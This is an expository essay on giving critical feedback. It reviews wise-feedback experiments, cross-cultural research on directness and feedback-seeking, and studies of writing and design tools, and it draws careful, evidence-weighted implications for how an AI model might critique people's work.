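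*Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues, 2013) reviews these laboratory experiments. College students received criticism of an essay they had written. When the critic added both parts of the wise message, Black students suspected less bias and said they were more motivated to revise, while White students' reactions didn't change. In follow-up experiments, neither part was enough alone. A high standard on its own leaves a student worrying about failing to reach it, and "you can do better" may only mean that terrible work could become mediocre. The published experiments measured what students said about their motivation, not what they then wrote.

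Yeager and colleagues tested the idea in schools. In their first experiment, 44 seventh-graders, half of them Black and half White, wrote an essay about a personal hero. Their teachers, all White, commented on the drafts as they normally would. The researchers then randomly attached to each essay one of two notes that the teacher had handwritten in advance. In the wise note, teachers wrote that they were giving the comments because of "very high expectations and I know that you can reach them". In the control note, they wrote only that the comments were there "so that you'll have feedback on your paper". Students had about a week to revise if they wanted to.

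The second experiment repeated this a year later with 44 new students, but the teachers now required a revision. The third, with 76 students at a New York high school, did not change the teachers' feedback. Some students spent 15 to 20 minutes at a computer reading statements, supposedly from older students, saying that teachers criticize people they believe in. Control groups read neutral statements or solved puzzles.

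| Experiment | Outcome | Black students, control → wise | White students, control → wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (44 students) | Share who revised | 17% → 71% | 62% → 87% |
| 2 (44 students) | Score of revised essay, out of 15 | 9.45 → 11.91 | 11.25 → 12.21 |
| 3 (76 students) | Grade at end of semester, out of 100 | 70.73 → 74.43 | 78.57 → 80.03 |

These figures adjust for differences such as the quality of the first draft or earlier grades. The raw revision rates for Black students in the first experiment were 27% (3 of 11) and 64% (7 of 11). The essay scores in the second experiment cover only the 35 students who handed in a revision. Students who received the wise note also made more than twice as many of their teacher's suggested corrections (5.54 against 2.19), a significant difference in both groups.

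In all three experiments, the effect in the table was statistically significant for Black students and not for White students, but this doesn't show that the effect was larger for Black students. When the researchers tested the difference between the two groups directly, it was far from significant for every outcome in the table. The data therefore give more support to the claim that the message helped students in general than to the claim that it helped Black students in particular.

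Trust seems to matter more than race alone. In the second experiment, Black students who had long mistrusted their school had an estimated score of 10.92 with the wise note and 6.88 with the other note, while those with high trust scored about 12 with either. These estimates come from very few students. Yeager and colleagues also calculate that, if the true effects were as large as the ones they measured, three studies of this size would all succeed only about 35% of the time. They find it reassuring that all three did, but it is also a reason to suspect that the true effects are smaller, since a small study usually has to overestimate an effect by chance to reach significance.

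The first attempt to repeat the school result in a new setting found no effect. In *Wise feedback and trust in higher education* (2024), 94 undergraduates received either a wise message or a control message with their instructor's criticism. The researchers point out that students in both groups trusted the university and their instructors highly from start to finish, so if wise feedback works by reducing mistrust, there was little to reduce. That explanation fits the pattern in the schools, and Yeager and colleagues had themselves suggested that getting into a selective university might ease students' mistrust. But it could also excuse almost any failure to replicate. A study with enough low-trust students would be a fairer test.

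Kalkstein, Walton and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Student-Teacher Relationships Through Feedback*, still describe the earlier field experiments as small-scale. They have built a course that trains teachers to give wise feedback. Its largest pilot, with 36 teachers, measured their confidence and understanding before and after the course, but the effect on students' work has not yet been measured. The course goes beyond a single sentence by having teachers survey their students about how criticism feels, discuss the results in class, and then keep explaining why they criticize.

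### What an assistant could truthfully say

An assistant could easily attach the teacher's note to every critique, but the note would probably be worth much less. An assurance tells people something about their ability only if the critic would be less likely to give it to someone without that ability. In terms of probability:

*p(able | assurance) / p(not able | assurance) = [p(assurance | able) / p(assurance | not able)] × [p(able) / p(not able)]*

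If an assistant assures everyone, its assurance gives no one a reason to change their mind, because they would have received it whether or not it was true.

The notes in the schools had the same defect, because the teachers wrote them in batches without knowing who would get which, and the researchers handed them out at random. But the students didn't know that. They saw a personal note in the handwriting of a teacher who had taught them for months. The researchers also included only students with average grades of B or C, because they expected failing students to find the note insincere, and top students to find it odd if their essay had little left to improve. Someone who pastes a first draft into a chatbot has no such history with it, and may have seen the same encouraging sentence under last week's draft. A chatbot that wrote "I know that you can reach them" would also be claiming knowledge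 it doesn't have.

Users may doubt an assistant for different reasons than students doubt a teacher. Some may suspect it of prejudice, but many probably wonder whether it has understood the work at all. The assistant can settle that doubt by quoting the sentence that fails, but not by expressing confidence in the author.

Wise feedback explains why the criticism is there, and that explanation seems to be the part that transfers. An assistant could tell the charity: "The funder asked three questions, so I checked the summary against each. Your budget sentence is exact about the sum and the period. The sentence about workshops needs to be as exact, and you probably already know most of what's missing." This gives the standard and a reason for confidence based on the draft itself. The assistant couldn't say this if the draft had no exact sentence.

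If the assistant has seen an earlier draft, it can also say what has improved, a kind of feedback that did well in Kluger and DeNisi's comparison. If it has no evidence that the author can reach the standard, it can still explain the standard and the next step without predicting success. None of the wise feedback experiments used an AI as the critic, so this advice is extrapolated from what seems to have made the teachers' notes credible.

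Reassurance also depends on the quality of the criticism it accompanies. Yeager and colleagues stress that the message helped students use their teachers' substantive comments and would not replace them. They expect the message to be ineffective, and probably counterproductive, where feedback is sparse or prejudiced. The same should hold for an assistant that misreads the work. Extra reasons to trust GPT-4 would not have helped the students in Munich whose correct answers it marked wrong.

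### Praise before, after and around criticism

Many people learn to put criticism between two compliments, a method managers call the feedback sandwich. There is little evidence that it works. In Cohen, Steele and Ross's experiments, Black students who got praise before the criticism reacted no better than those who got the criticism alone. In the first school experiment, teachers often gave the control group ordinary encouragement, writing remarks such as "Very thoughtful paragraph" next to their corrections, but most of the Black students in that group still didn't revise.

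Neither experiment tested the same praise at both the beginning and the end of the feedback, so they don't show which order is best. They do suggest that compliments alone don't make people trust the criticism that comes with them. An assistant can reasonably vary the order for different recipients, as long as the verdict stays clear to them. Ending with a compliment is risky if it sounds like a more favorable verdict than the one already given.

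What the praise refers to probably matters more than where it appears in the feedback. *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* presents Writor, a writing tool that borrows its approach from university writing centres, where tutors go through drafts with students. These centres began in the 1940s largely to clean up papers, and from the 1980s shifted towards helping students become better writers. Writing-centre literature recommends specific praise and empathy to keep students working.

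Writor's designers interviewed ten tutors about how they do this. Six said they ask students how they feel, and five said they use compliments or other encouragement. One tutor reassures students who have impostor syndrome or are writing in a second language that their writing is already strong. This may be honest from a tutor who has just read the draft, but an assistant that told every anxious or non-native writer the same thing would be basing its judgment on the person instead of the work.

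Thirty writing instructors, tutors and AI researchers reviewed Writor and judged its approach to be as good as or better than that of commercial chatbots. The educators most sceptical of AI supported it most strongly. The reviewers found that it left writers in control of their drafts, but didn't think it matched the depth of human teaching.

Praise in a critique is useful if it helps the author revise. Telling a charity that "the sentence with the sum and the period is clear and can stay" keeps it from rewriting the one sentence that works. "Your passion comes through" may be true, but it doesn't help the charity revise.

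### Pointing out a problem or solving it

Writor also does not write text that the student could copy, because its designers fear that ready-made text takes the work, and the learning, away from the writer. *VizCrit* gives some evidence on that fear from a study of 36 novice designers. Each revised a poster-like design that lacked a clear visual hierarchy, consistent alignment, enough white space and a unified style.

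Twelve participants had only textbook explanations of the design principles. Another twelve could also see the principles drawn onto their own design, for example with colours showing which text was most prominent, but the tool didn't mark anything as wrong. The last twelve saw the faults in their design marked in red and suggested fixes in green.

| Average result | Textbook | Principles shown on the design | Faults marked, with solutions |
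|---|---|---|---|
| Faults left in the final design | 1.92 | 1.54 | 0.75 |
| Designers' own creativity score | 65.08 | 71.61 | 83 |
| Experts' creativity score, out of 10 | 7.04 | 4.96 | 5.04 |
| Gain on a test of the principles | 0.33 | 0.73 | 1.04 |

The only significant differences in the table were that people with solutions left fewer faults and felt more creative than people with the textbook. The researchers had expected solutions to hinder learning, and twelve people in each group are too few to rule that out. The experts, who were members of the research team, scored the textbook group about two points higher for creativity, but that difference may be due to chance.

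Behaviour differed in ways the final scores don't capture. People who were given solutions acted on 82% of the feedback they viewed and stopped to reflect on 15% of it. For people who only saw the principles on their design, the figures were 42% and 34%. One woman kept enlarging her title because a warning that puzzled her wouldn't go away. Many people in the group without marked faults noticed a large empty area and thought of something to put there. Nobody with marked faults did, apparently because they were busy with the red boxes. An author given a list of solutions can end up looking only at what is on it, so leaving a problem off the list does more harm.

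The study doesn't show whether offering solutions works better than only naming the faults, because every group that saw the faults also saw the fixes. Most of the benefit may have come from marking the faults. The nine design experts who helped build the tool generally switched between the two approaches. One would begin with a neutral comment and give a direct instruction only if the problem persisted. Another said that a rushed designer sometimes just needs the fix.

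Those habits suggest a reasonable default for an assistant. It can correct a misspelt name, because there is only one right answer and the author loses nothing. A chapter that drags may have several good remedies, so the assistant can say where and why a reader is likely to lose interest, then offer options if the author wants them. The charity's summary needs facts that only the charity has. If the assistant fills the gap with "40 young people aged 11 to 16", the summary will look finished but may be false.

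## How feedback norms differ among cultures, and how good the evidence is

Much of the research on how people take criticism, including the school experiments on wise feedback, took place in the United States, but assistants have users everywhere. Common advice about foreign colleagues is to be direct with the Dutch, for example, and indirect with Thais. This advice is hard to follow because "direct" can mean at least four things, and much of the evidence for it is weak. Even good evidence about a country is little help in predicting how one user will take criticism.

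### Four meanings of "direct"

Explicitness is whether the critic states the fault, as in "The draft doesn't say who will take part." A critic could instead tell the charity how well its last application described the participants, and leave the author to work out that the new one doesn't describe them. Erin Meyer, a professor at the business school INSEAD, recommends this method in INSEAD Knowledge's *The Pitfalls of Giving Feedback Across Cultures* for an American whose Thai co-workers had found him a bully. She writes that if he praised the examples in last week's presentation, a Thai colleague would understand that the examples in this morning's were poor.

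Softening is how mild the critic makes the fault sound. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped the engines of a British Airways plane over Indonesia. Meyer's *Giving Negative Feedback Across Cultures* quotes the captain as telling the passengers, "We have a small problem in that all four engines have failed." The word "small" softens the news a great deal, but the captain stated the fault in full, so nobody on board could have missed it.

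Privacy here means who else hears the criticism. Meyer describes Olga, a Ukrainian manager in the United States, who told a colleague in private that her payroll mistakes "absolutely cannot continue". When they continued, Olga called them unacceptable in an email to another manager and copied the colleague in. The colleague was so upset that she asked to change jobs. The criticism was both unsoftened and shared with another manager, so we can't tell from the story which of the two upset her.

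Permission refers to who may criticize whom. In a strict hierarchy, a manager may be blunt with a junior who would never dare to be blunt in return, so feedback within one office can be very direct or very indirect depending on who gives it.

Comparisons between countries often mix these up. Meyer contrasts the Thai manager, who learns never to criticize a colleague openly or in front of others, with the Dutch manager, who learns to give the message straight. The Thai half of this is largely about privacy and the Dutch half about candour. (In an almost identical sentence in another of her articles, the manager who never criticizes openly is Chinese.)

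Most conversations with an assistant are private, and it isn't clear what standing people think software has to criticize them. In every sentence, the assistant decides how explicit to be and how much to soften the criticism, and these choices carry different risks. "The draft doesn't quite say who will take part yet" is soft but still states the problem. Praise for an earlier application conveys the problem only to a reader who knows that such praise implies criticism of the current draft.

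### Erin Meyer's scale

Meyer's book *The Culture Map* places countries on eight scales of behaviour at work. Her *What's Your Cultural Profile?* defines one of them, Evaluating, as a measure of whether people prefer frank or diplomatic criticism. She separates it from Communicating, which measures how much people say explicitly and how much they leave others to infer. The French generally imply more than Americans do, but they criticize much more directly. Spaniards and Mexicans imply about equally, but Spaniards criticize more frankly. Americans are at the explicit extreme of Communicating (Batista, 2015, *Erin Meyer on Culture and Communication*), yet Meyer says they may give three compliments for every criticism.

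According to Business Monthly's *Book Review*, the book describes countries including Russia, the Netherlands, Germany, France, Norway, Italy, Australia, Denmark and Spain as direct with negative feedback. It describes others as indirect, including Mexico, Argentina, the Central Asian countries and most African nations. Grouping most African nations together shows how coarse these categories can be.

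Upgraders such as "totally" and "absolutely" strengthen a criticism, and downgraders such as "slightly", "sort of" and "maybe" weaken it. More direct cultures use more upgraders and more indirect ones use more downgraders, according to Meyer (2014), in *How To Say “This is Crap” in Different Cultures*. Understatement also weakens a criticism, as when someone says "We are not quite there yet" about work that is nowhere near finished.

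Outsiders can miss such criticism completely. Marcus Klopfer, a German finance director, had a British boss who "suggested that I think about" doing something differently. Klopfer took this as a suggestion, thought about it and decided not to. His boss had meant it as a softened order, and reprimanded him for insubordination. Klopfer says he almost lost his job over the misunderstanding.

Klopfer now ignores the soft words when he listens to British colleagues and adds some when he speaks to them. He offers "a few small suggestions" and ends by saying they can take or leave them. He reports that this works, presumably because his colleagues know how to interpret it. Someone who didn't would think the suggestions were small and optional, and if they were neither, Klopfer would have misinformed that person.

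People can also adapt too far. Kwang Young-Su, a Korean manager in the Netherlands, followed a friend's advice to be as blunt with the Dutch as they were with him. His colleagues found him so aggressive that they could hardly work with him. Meyer concludes that people shouldn't imitate a culture more direct than their own. An assistant that had learned only that the Dutch are direct could easily repeat Kwang's mistake.

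### What the scale rests on

These stories show that misunderstandings happen, but not how often, or whether Meyer has placed each country correctly. On her website she attributes the positions to "research conducted by the author and other experts". The magazine ai:sight mentions thousands of interviews with senior leaders in over 62 countries, while the website thinkers.in gives about 180,000 interviews in about 57. Even the larger number would prove little unless readers knew what the questions were, how interviewers chose people, and how much the answers varied. Senior leaders are also an unusual group, and what they say about performance reviews may not apply to a student getting feedback on a short story.

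According to Shortform's *The Culture Map by Erin Meyer*, online reviewers who dislike Meyer's book say it relies too heavily on anecdotes from her time at INSEAD and lacks concrete evidence. Some add that describing a country's norms without enough evidence perpetuates harmful stereotypes.

Meyer answers, according to Shortform's *Erin Meyer's The Culture Map*, that each country's position on the scale is only the midpoint of the behaviour its people find acceptable, which leaves room for individuals and regions to differ. She also warns on her website that individuals can vary considerably, and that not all Dutch people are equally outspoken. Meyer (2023) told an audience at FIFA, football's governing body, that only the gap between countries matters, not a country's place on the scale.

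The midpoint argument is reasonable, but a midpoint is of little use unless we know how wide the range around it is. Klopfer's trouble was predictable if the British and German ranges hardly overlap, but if they mostly overlap, he may just have had an unusually indirect boss. Looking only at the gaps between cultures doesn't help much, because the gap between two poorly measured positions is also poorly measured. The scale seems most useful as a list of things that can go wrong between two people, and much less useful for predicting what one of them wants.

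Meyer also asked more than 3,000 executives on her courses whether they would immediately give clear feedback to a colleague who had made mistakes in a sales presentation. Ninety percent said they would, and the result was consistent across cultures, industries, genders and job levels. But when she asked whether their teammates would do the same, most said they probably wouldn't. This is a reason to be careful with interviews, since people's statements about how they criticize may reflect what they admire more than what they do.

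### Asking for criticism

People ask an assistant for a critique, and they may differ in how they ask. In *The Impact of Culture on Feedback-Seeking Behavior*, Sully de Luque and Sommer (2000) set out a theory of such differences in workplaces. They start from three drawbacks of seeking feedback: the effort, the loss of face, and the risk of misreading what one hears. People can ask directly, ask indirectly (for example by raising the subject in general terms), or monitor, which means watching how others react to them and to their colleagues. They then predict how four broad cultural patterns affect the feedback organisations give and how individuals seek it.

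| Cultural pattern | How organisations give feedback | How individuals seek it |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic (work and personal relationships overlap, and much of the meaning lies in context) | Through context and implicit messages | Worry more about face; monitor and ask indirectly |
| Low tolerance for ambiguity | Through formal rules and procedures | Seek more when uncertain, and mind the costs less |
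| Collectivist | More about the group | Monitor and ask indirectly |
| High status identity (rank matters a great deal) | From the top down | See higher costs; monitor, ask indirectly, and prefer peers to bosses or subordinates |

They predict the reverse for the opposite patterns. For instance, they expect people in individualist cultures to ask for feedback more directly, but they don't expect people in collectivist cultures to want it any less.

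The article contains no new data and describes research on the subject as having barely begun. It predicts that organisations in collectivist cultures will concentrate on feedback about the group, but it also cites an earlier study by Christopher Earley and colleagues, which found that people in collectivist societies valued feedback about individuals as well. The patterns can also conflict. For example, someone who hates uncertainty has a strong reason to ask the boss for feedback, but living in a strict hierarchy is a strong reason not to.

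If the theory is right, people who would never ask a manager for feedback may ask an assistant, since they would probably lose less face by asking software. The assistant may also misread indirect requests. A user who asks "Is this the usual format?" might want a full critique, and an assistant that only answers the question would not provide it.

### Giving criticism in the United States and China

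People in collectivist countries are often said to avoid criticism because it endangers relationships. *Cross-cultural differences in giving critical feedback* (Zhu, 2023), a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, tested this with 200 people in the United States and 184 in China. Each participant thought of a friend who lacked some skill, described a shortcoming the two had never discussed, and imagined raising it. They rated the likely consequences from 1 to 7 and their willingness to speak from 1 to 8. The last column of the table shows the difference between the countries divided by the typical spread of answers within them.

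| Rating | United States | China | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to give the feedback | 4.28 | 4.65 | +0.19 |
| Expected usefulness to the friend | 3.78 | 4.44 | +0.56 |
| Expected hurt to the friend's feelings | 4.69 | 4.35 | −0.22 |
| Expected harm to the speaker's reputation | 4.45 | 4.18 | −0.32 |
| Expected harm to the relationship | 3.93 | 3.92 | −0.01 |

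In the last row, Chinese participants were no more worried about the friendship than Americans were, contrary to the familiar account. With samples of this size, a small true difference remains possible, up to about 0.4 points in either direction. Chinese participants were slightly more willing to speak up, though this difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). The clearest difference was that Chinese participants had more faith that the criticism would help. Of the four expected consequences that Zhu tested as explanations, only this one accounted for their greater willingness.

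People who expected more harm to the friendship were considerably less willing to speak. This worry helps explain why individuals differ, but not why the two countries do.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Women made up 75% of the Chinese sample and 42% of the American one, and the participants came from two survey platforms. They also reported what they would do, and Meyer's executives show that such reports can be a poor guide to behavior. Still, Zhu's result and Meyer's description of China may both be right, because Zhu asked about a friend, whom one can talk to alone, while Meyer was writing about colleagues and criticism in front of others.

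### Taking criticism

Psychologists have studied responses to failure in more depth, often through the idea of self-enhancement, the wish to see oneself in a good light. *Cross-cultural differences in responses to feedback* (Stone-Romero and Stone, 2002) argues that this wish is far more common in individualist cultures and leads people there to protect their self-esteem when they should be learning from criticism. For *Cultural differences in self-evaluation* (2001), Heine, Kitayama and Lehman had Canadian and Japanese students fail privately at a creativity task. The Canadians discounted the bad result, while the Japanese were highly responsive to it.

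The best-known experiments measured behavior, which avoids some of the problems with questionnaires. *Divergent consequences of success and failure in Japan and North America* (Heine, Kitayama and colleagues, 2001) found that North Americans who had failed at a task persisted less at a similar one than those who had succeeded, while Japanese participants who had failed persisted more.

In *Self-Improving Motivations and Collectivism*, Heine and Raineri (2009) describe one of these experiments, which they repeated in Chile. Students took a supposed creativity test in which they had to find the word that connects three others, such as "dream" for sleep, fantasy and day. Some got easy items and others hard ones, and a false table of other students' results convinced them they had done well or badly. A computer then appeared to crash. The experimenter left to get help, giving the students a sheet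 with more word puzzles on one side and a tracing puzzle on the other, and said that neither was part of the study. From another room, the experimenter timed how long the students worked on each, for up to 20 minutes.

The Japanese students spent longer on the word puzzles after failure than after success, by about 0.7 standard deviations if the groups were equal in size (p < 0.002). The Americans spent longer after success, by about 0.4 standard deviations, but chance could explain that difference (p = 0.10). So this experiment gives good evidence of greater persistence after failure in Japan, but only weak evidence that Americans persist less.

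The 60 Chilean students fitted neither pattern. They spent about the same time on the word puzzles whether they had succeeded (129 seconds) or failed (134). They spent 539 seconds on the tracing puzzle after success and 246 after failure, a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations. Heine and Raineri interpret this as a wish for self-improvement, because students who had mastered one task looked for another. But the students who failed also spent less time on the two puzzles combined, about 380 seconds against 668, which looks at least as much like discouragement.

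"Collectivist" seems too broad a label to predict how people take criticism. Heine and Raineri cite studies that found more self-critical views among Mexicans and Native Americans than in comparison groups of North Americans, but other studies found no such tendency among Israeli Druze or Maori. Researchers disagree even about Japan. Jonathon Brown and Chihiro Kobayashi found that Japanese people rate themselves more favourably than they rate others. Heine (2003) disputes their work and argues that the question has to be settled by considering all the studies together.

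People can believe criticism is well meant and still be hurt by it. In *I know your intention is good, but I still feel bad*, Shao and Martin (2020) ran two experiments with 528 participants on leaders who give feedback angrily. In Western cultures, anger made people less likely to believe that the leader wanted to help them develop, which led them to judge the leader less effective. This effect was weaker or absent in East Asian cultures, where people more readily put the group first and accept its hierarchy. But anger produced the same negative emotions in both, and those emotions also affected how people judged the leader. The experiments don't support the idea that harshness is fine with people used to stern bosses, so an assistant has no good reason to be harsh with them.

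### Correction in the classroom

Research on schools covers more of the world. In *Cultural Variation in the Effectiveness of Feedback on Students’ Mistakes*, Eriksson, Lindvall and colleagues (2020) used 2015 data from TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, on more than 450,000 pupils in 49 countries. Pupils in the fourth and eighth grades rated how much they agreed that "My teacher tells me how to do better when I make a mistake". The researchers averaged the answers in each class and estimated how this average was related to test scores in each country.

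More of this feedback was associated with higher scores only in some countries. These countries tended to be more religious and to have high power distance, meaning that people accept unequal power as normal. Eriksson and colleagues had predicted this pattern because they expected pupils to accept correction more readily from a teacher with more authority.

These interpretations assume that the relation between feedback and scores is causal, but it may not be. Teachers may correct struggling classes more, which would make correction look useless or harmful when it is a response to difficulty. The question also distinguished poorly between students, since 93% of fourth-graders and 85% of eighth-graders agreed with it at least a little. It covered whether teachers said how to improve, not whether they said it kindly, harshly or in front of the class.

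In the same data, practice can follow national values only loosely. Among eighth-grade mathematics pupils, those in South Korea reported the least feedback of this kind, averaging 2.67 out of 4, and those in Turkey reported the most, averaging 3.63. Yet the two countries have similar power distance scores, 60 and 66 out of 100. Some of the gap may come from differences in how readily pupils agree with a statement, a common problem when researchers compare questionnaires across countries.

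Video studies give more direct evidence of what teachers do. Eriksson and colleagues describe a video study of 60 eighth-grade mathematics lessons, in which American teachers tended to play down mistakes, while Italian teachers more often made them seem worse, for example by showing their disappointment. The Italian pupils took responsibility for their mistakes, while the American pupils rarely blamed themselves. In another comparison, American and Chinese pupils made mistakes about equally often, but the American teachers made more statements about them and the Chinese teachers asked more questions. When they asked questions, the Americans tended to ask whether the answer was right, while the Chinese teachers asked pupils to correct or explain the mistake. "Direct" and "indirect" don't describe this difference well, because a question can expose a mistake as plainly as a statement.

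Praise may also matter less in some places. *Effects of Ability and Effort Praise on Children's Failure Attribution* found that Chinese children who were told only how well they had done recovered from a later failure as well as those praised for effort. The researchers suggest that the children already attributed results to hard work, so the praise added little. They also cite similar findings elsewhere, so the result may not be specific to China.

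### What a national average says about one person

Suppose an assistant knows that one user is Chinese and another American, and wants to guess which is more willing to criticize a friend. Zhu's figures give a rough answer. If the ratings follow a bell curve in each country, with means *m* and standard deviations *s*, the chance that a random Chinese participant (C) is more willing than a random American (U) is

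*P(C > U) = Φ[(m_C − m_U) / √(s_C² + s_U²)]*

where *Φ* is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the value in brackets. With means of 4.65 and 4.28 and standard deviations of 1.70 and 2.11, the value is about 0.14 and the chance is 55%. A coin toss would give 50%. Even for expected usefulness, where the countries differed most, the chance is only 65%. Nationality accounts for about 1% of the variation among participants in willingness, and about 7% in expected usefulness.

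These percentages are low because people in the same country differ so much. A larger survey could establish beyond doubt that the countries' averages differ, but it would not improve an assistant's guess about one user.

Cultural values also vary more within countries than between them. In *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) combined 558 studies based on the work of Geert Hofstede, who compared countries by surveying IBM staff. Only 16 to 21% of the variation lay between countries for the four values they examined: power distance, individualism, uncertainty avoidance and masculinity (the weight people give to competition and success over care and quality of life).

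If people's scores on such a value have a standard deviation of 10 points, an assistant that guesses the world average for everyone will typically be wrong by about 10 points. If it guesses the average for each person's country instead, and 20% of the variation lies between countries, its typical error falls to about 8.9 points (10 × √0.8).

Even this is probably too optimistic for individuals, because Taras and colleagues analysed sample averages, and averaging removes most of the differences between people in the same sample. Hofstede himself found that country explained only 4.2% of the variation in individual answers. At that rate, knowing someone's country would reduce the typical error in predicting their answers by only about 2%.

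### Profession, seniority and practice

Taras and colleagues also tested whether other groupings work better than country. They sorted samples into seven occupations: workers, clerks, professionals, middle managers, top managers, students and graduate students. Occupation accounted for about half the variation in power distance, far more than country did, even though there were 32 countries and regions. Occupation also did better than country on individualism, but it did worse on masculinity, accounting for 12.8% of the variation compared with 18.5% for country. Grouping by age or gender was of little use.

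They suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may have work values closer to those of a lawyer in Shanghai than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away, but this is an illustration they didn't test. Their categories also combine occupation with rank, so the results can't show whether a senior engineer is more like other engineers or more like senior people in other occupations.

The 558 studies are only indirect evidence for advice about critiques, because they measured values and not how people criticize. Taras and colleagues accept that country may be the best guide to other parts of culture, such as language and customs. Downgraders, words such as "maybe" that soften a criticism, are partly a matter of language. Nationality may therefore predict how someone softens a criticism better than it predicts their attitude to authority, but nobody seems to have measured this.

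There is even less evidence on training in critique. None of these studies compared people who regularly have their work criticized, such as designers or journalists, with people from the same country who don't. Klopfer, a German, learned to recognize when a British suggestion was an order, which suggests that practice matters. An architect from Bangkok who has defended designs to colleagues for ten years may well want plainer criticism than a first-time novelist from Amsterdam, although national averages would suggest the opposite.

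## Judging the work before choosing the words

An assistant can't help the Bangkok architect or the Amsterdam novelist until it knows what is wrong with the building or the book, whatever form of criticism each prefers. So it makes sense to judge the work first and then consider how the recipient likes to receive criticism. An assistant that tries to do both at once can easily leave out a fault because it is awkward to mention.

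Judging the work takes five steps: establishing what it is for, listing findings with their evidence, checking that each fault is real, ranking the faults by how much they harm the work, and deciding on a verdict. Nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence, but there is evidence on several steps.

### Purpose, audience, stage and stakes

A critic needs to know what the work should achieve, who will read it, how finished it is, and what happens if it fails. The charity's three-sentence summary has to win a grant from one funder, but it would be a reasonable start as notes for a colleague before a planning meeting. The stage affects which faults are worth raising, since a novelist can still move a chapter in a first draft but mostly needs to hear about errors in the proofs. The stakes affect how much checking the work deserves.

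Users often leave some of this out, so the assistant has to decide whether to ask. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, treat this as a calculation. The assistant should ask if

*V(ask) > V(act)*

*V(ask)* is how useful the reply will probably be once the assistant has the user's answer, minus the trouble the question causes the user. *V(act)* is how useful an immediate reply will probably be, taking into account the chance that the user corrects it.

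Suppose an assistant is 80% sure that a CV is for an American employer. Suppose also that a critique by the right standard is worth 10 points to the user, one by the wrong standard is worth 2, and asking which standard applies subtracts 1. Giving the critique immediately is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 points on average, and asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the assistant should ask. But if the user would notice and correct a wrong guess, and this subtracted 3 points, a wrong guess would be worth 10 − 3 = 7. Giving the critique immediately would then be worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 9.4, so the assistant should do that instead.

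Similarly, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found in experiments that when users could easily correct an answer, asking them a question often brought no extra benefit. But a language model simulated the users, and the task was answering ambiguous questions, so the results support the reasoning more than any particular threshold.

Users can only correct an assumption they can see, so an assistant that proceeds on an assumption should state it at the top, for example, "I've read this as a CV for an American employer." If the charity had pasted in its summary without the funder's instructions, the assistant should have asked for them, because every important finding depends on the instructions. If only the word limit were missing, the assistant could have assumed one.

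Answering an assistant's questions can also make people check its advice less carefully. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. This group was more satisfied than the others, but spent less time examining the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones that broke a stated requirement. They were more likely to accept a mistake if it was in a part of the decision that a question had covered. An author who has answered questions about the audience may likewise trust the critique too much. One question that matters is probably better than five, and the critique should still state the standard it used.

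### What the author is trying to do

Professional work often has to meet a standard that the author didn't choose. The funder decides what a grant summary must contain, and the law determines whether a contract is valid. For *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), finance experts listed common errors in real documents. These included conflicting clauses, wrong legal references and ambiguous wording in contracts and legal documents, and wrong calculations, units and dates in research reports. An author can't excuse any of these errors by saying they were intentional.

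Creative work should be judged partly by what its author intended. A novelist may want the middle of a book about a siege to feel slow, so a critic who calls that slowness a fault may be criticizing the book for doing what the novelist intended.

Artists have methods for dealing with this. The choreographer Liz Lerman devised one of the best known, the Critical Response Process, in 1990. It has four steps:

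1. Responders say what they found meaningful, interesting or striking in the work.
2. The artist asks questions about the work, and responders answer them, with opinions if the question calls for them.
3. Responders ask the artist neutral questions, which have no opinion hidden in them.
4. Responders offer opinions on named subjects, and the artist may decline to hear them.

The third step is harder than it sounds. Barnette's *Designing Questions for Crucial Conversations in the Classroom* quotes an example from a book by Lerman and John Borstel. The question "Why is the cake so dry?" contains the opinion that the cake is dry. The neutral version is "What kind of texture and consistency are you aiming for in this cake?"

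A responder who asks this neutral question still thinks the cake is dry. According to ASU News' *Feedback that inspires* (2023), responders may notice problems during the first step, but they hold those comments for later. The baker's answer then helps them decide whether the dryness is a fault. It's fine if the baker wanted a rusk, but if the baker wanted a sponge, the responder has found a fault and knows which standard the cake fails.

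An assistant can do the same with the siege novel by asking what pace the author wants in the middle chapters. If the author wants readers to share the boredom of the besieged, slowness alone is no longer a fault, but the assistant can still judge how well the chapters serve that aim. It might find that the boredom is clear by chapter nine and the next three chapters only repeat it, or that readers can't tell who is speaking. The assistant can also cover both cases in a single reply, giving one judgment if the slowness is deliberate and another if it isn't.

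The fourth step is usually worded as "I have an opinion about _____, would you like to hear it?" An artist who declines to hear an opinion about the ending still knows that someone has one, and can't mistake silence for approval. Someone who asks an assistant what is wrong with a story has already given permission.

The process has many admirers. *4 Steps to Useful Critiques*, in Writer's Digest, describes ten years of using it in a monthly playwrights' group and reports that it works just as well between two people. But testimonials don't show that it leads to better plays, and its fixed order would be tedious for someone who wants a quick opinion on a cover letter. The most useful parts for an assistant are the neutral question and the habit of waiting to mention a suspected fault until the author has answered.

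### Whose standard applies

Standards of quality also differ between cultures. *Kishōtenketsu* is the Japanese name for a four-part story structure that introduces a situation, develops it, brings in something apparently unrelated, and then connects the two. Such a story doesn't need a conflict, though many Western writing guides treat conflict as essential. American business reports usually open with the recommendation, while readers elsewhere may expect the background and reasons first. Many German CVs include a photograph, which American employers generally don't want.

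Some of these conventions are firmer than others. An applicant can look up what an employer wants on a CV, but storytelling conventions are looser, and plenty of Japanese novels are full of conflict. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) notes that narrative studies have no consensus about what makes a story good.

A workable rule is that the intended audience may change the standard and the author's nationality may not. A German applying to a firm in Chicago should hear that the photograph is a mistake, and so should an American. If either of them applies to a firm in Munich that expects one, the photograph can stay. In terms of probability:

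*p(fault | work, audience, intention, nationality) = p(fault | work, audience, intention)*

Once the assistant knows who the work is for and what the author is trying to do, knowing the author's nationality doesn't help it judge whether something is a fault.

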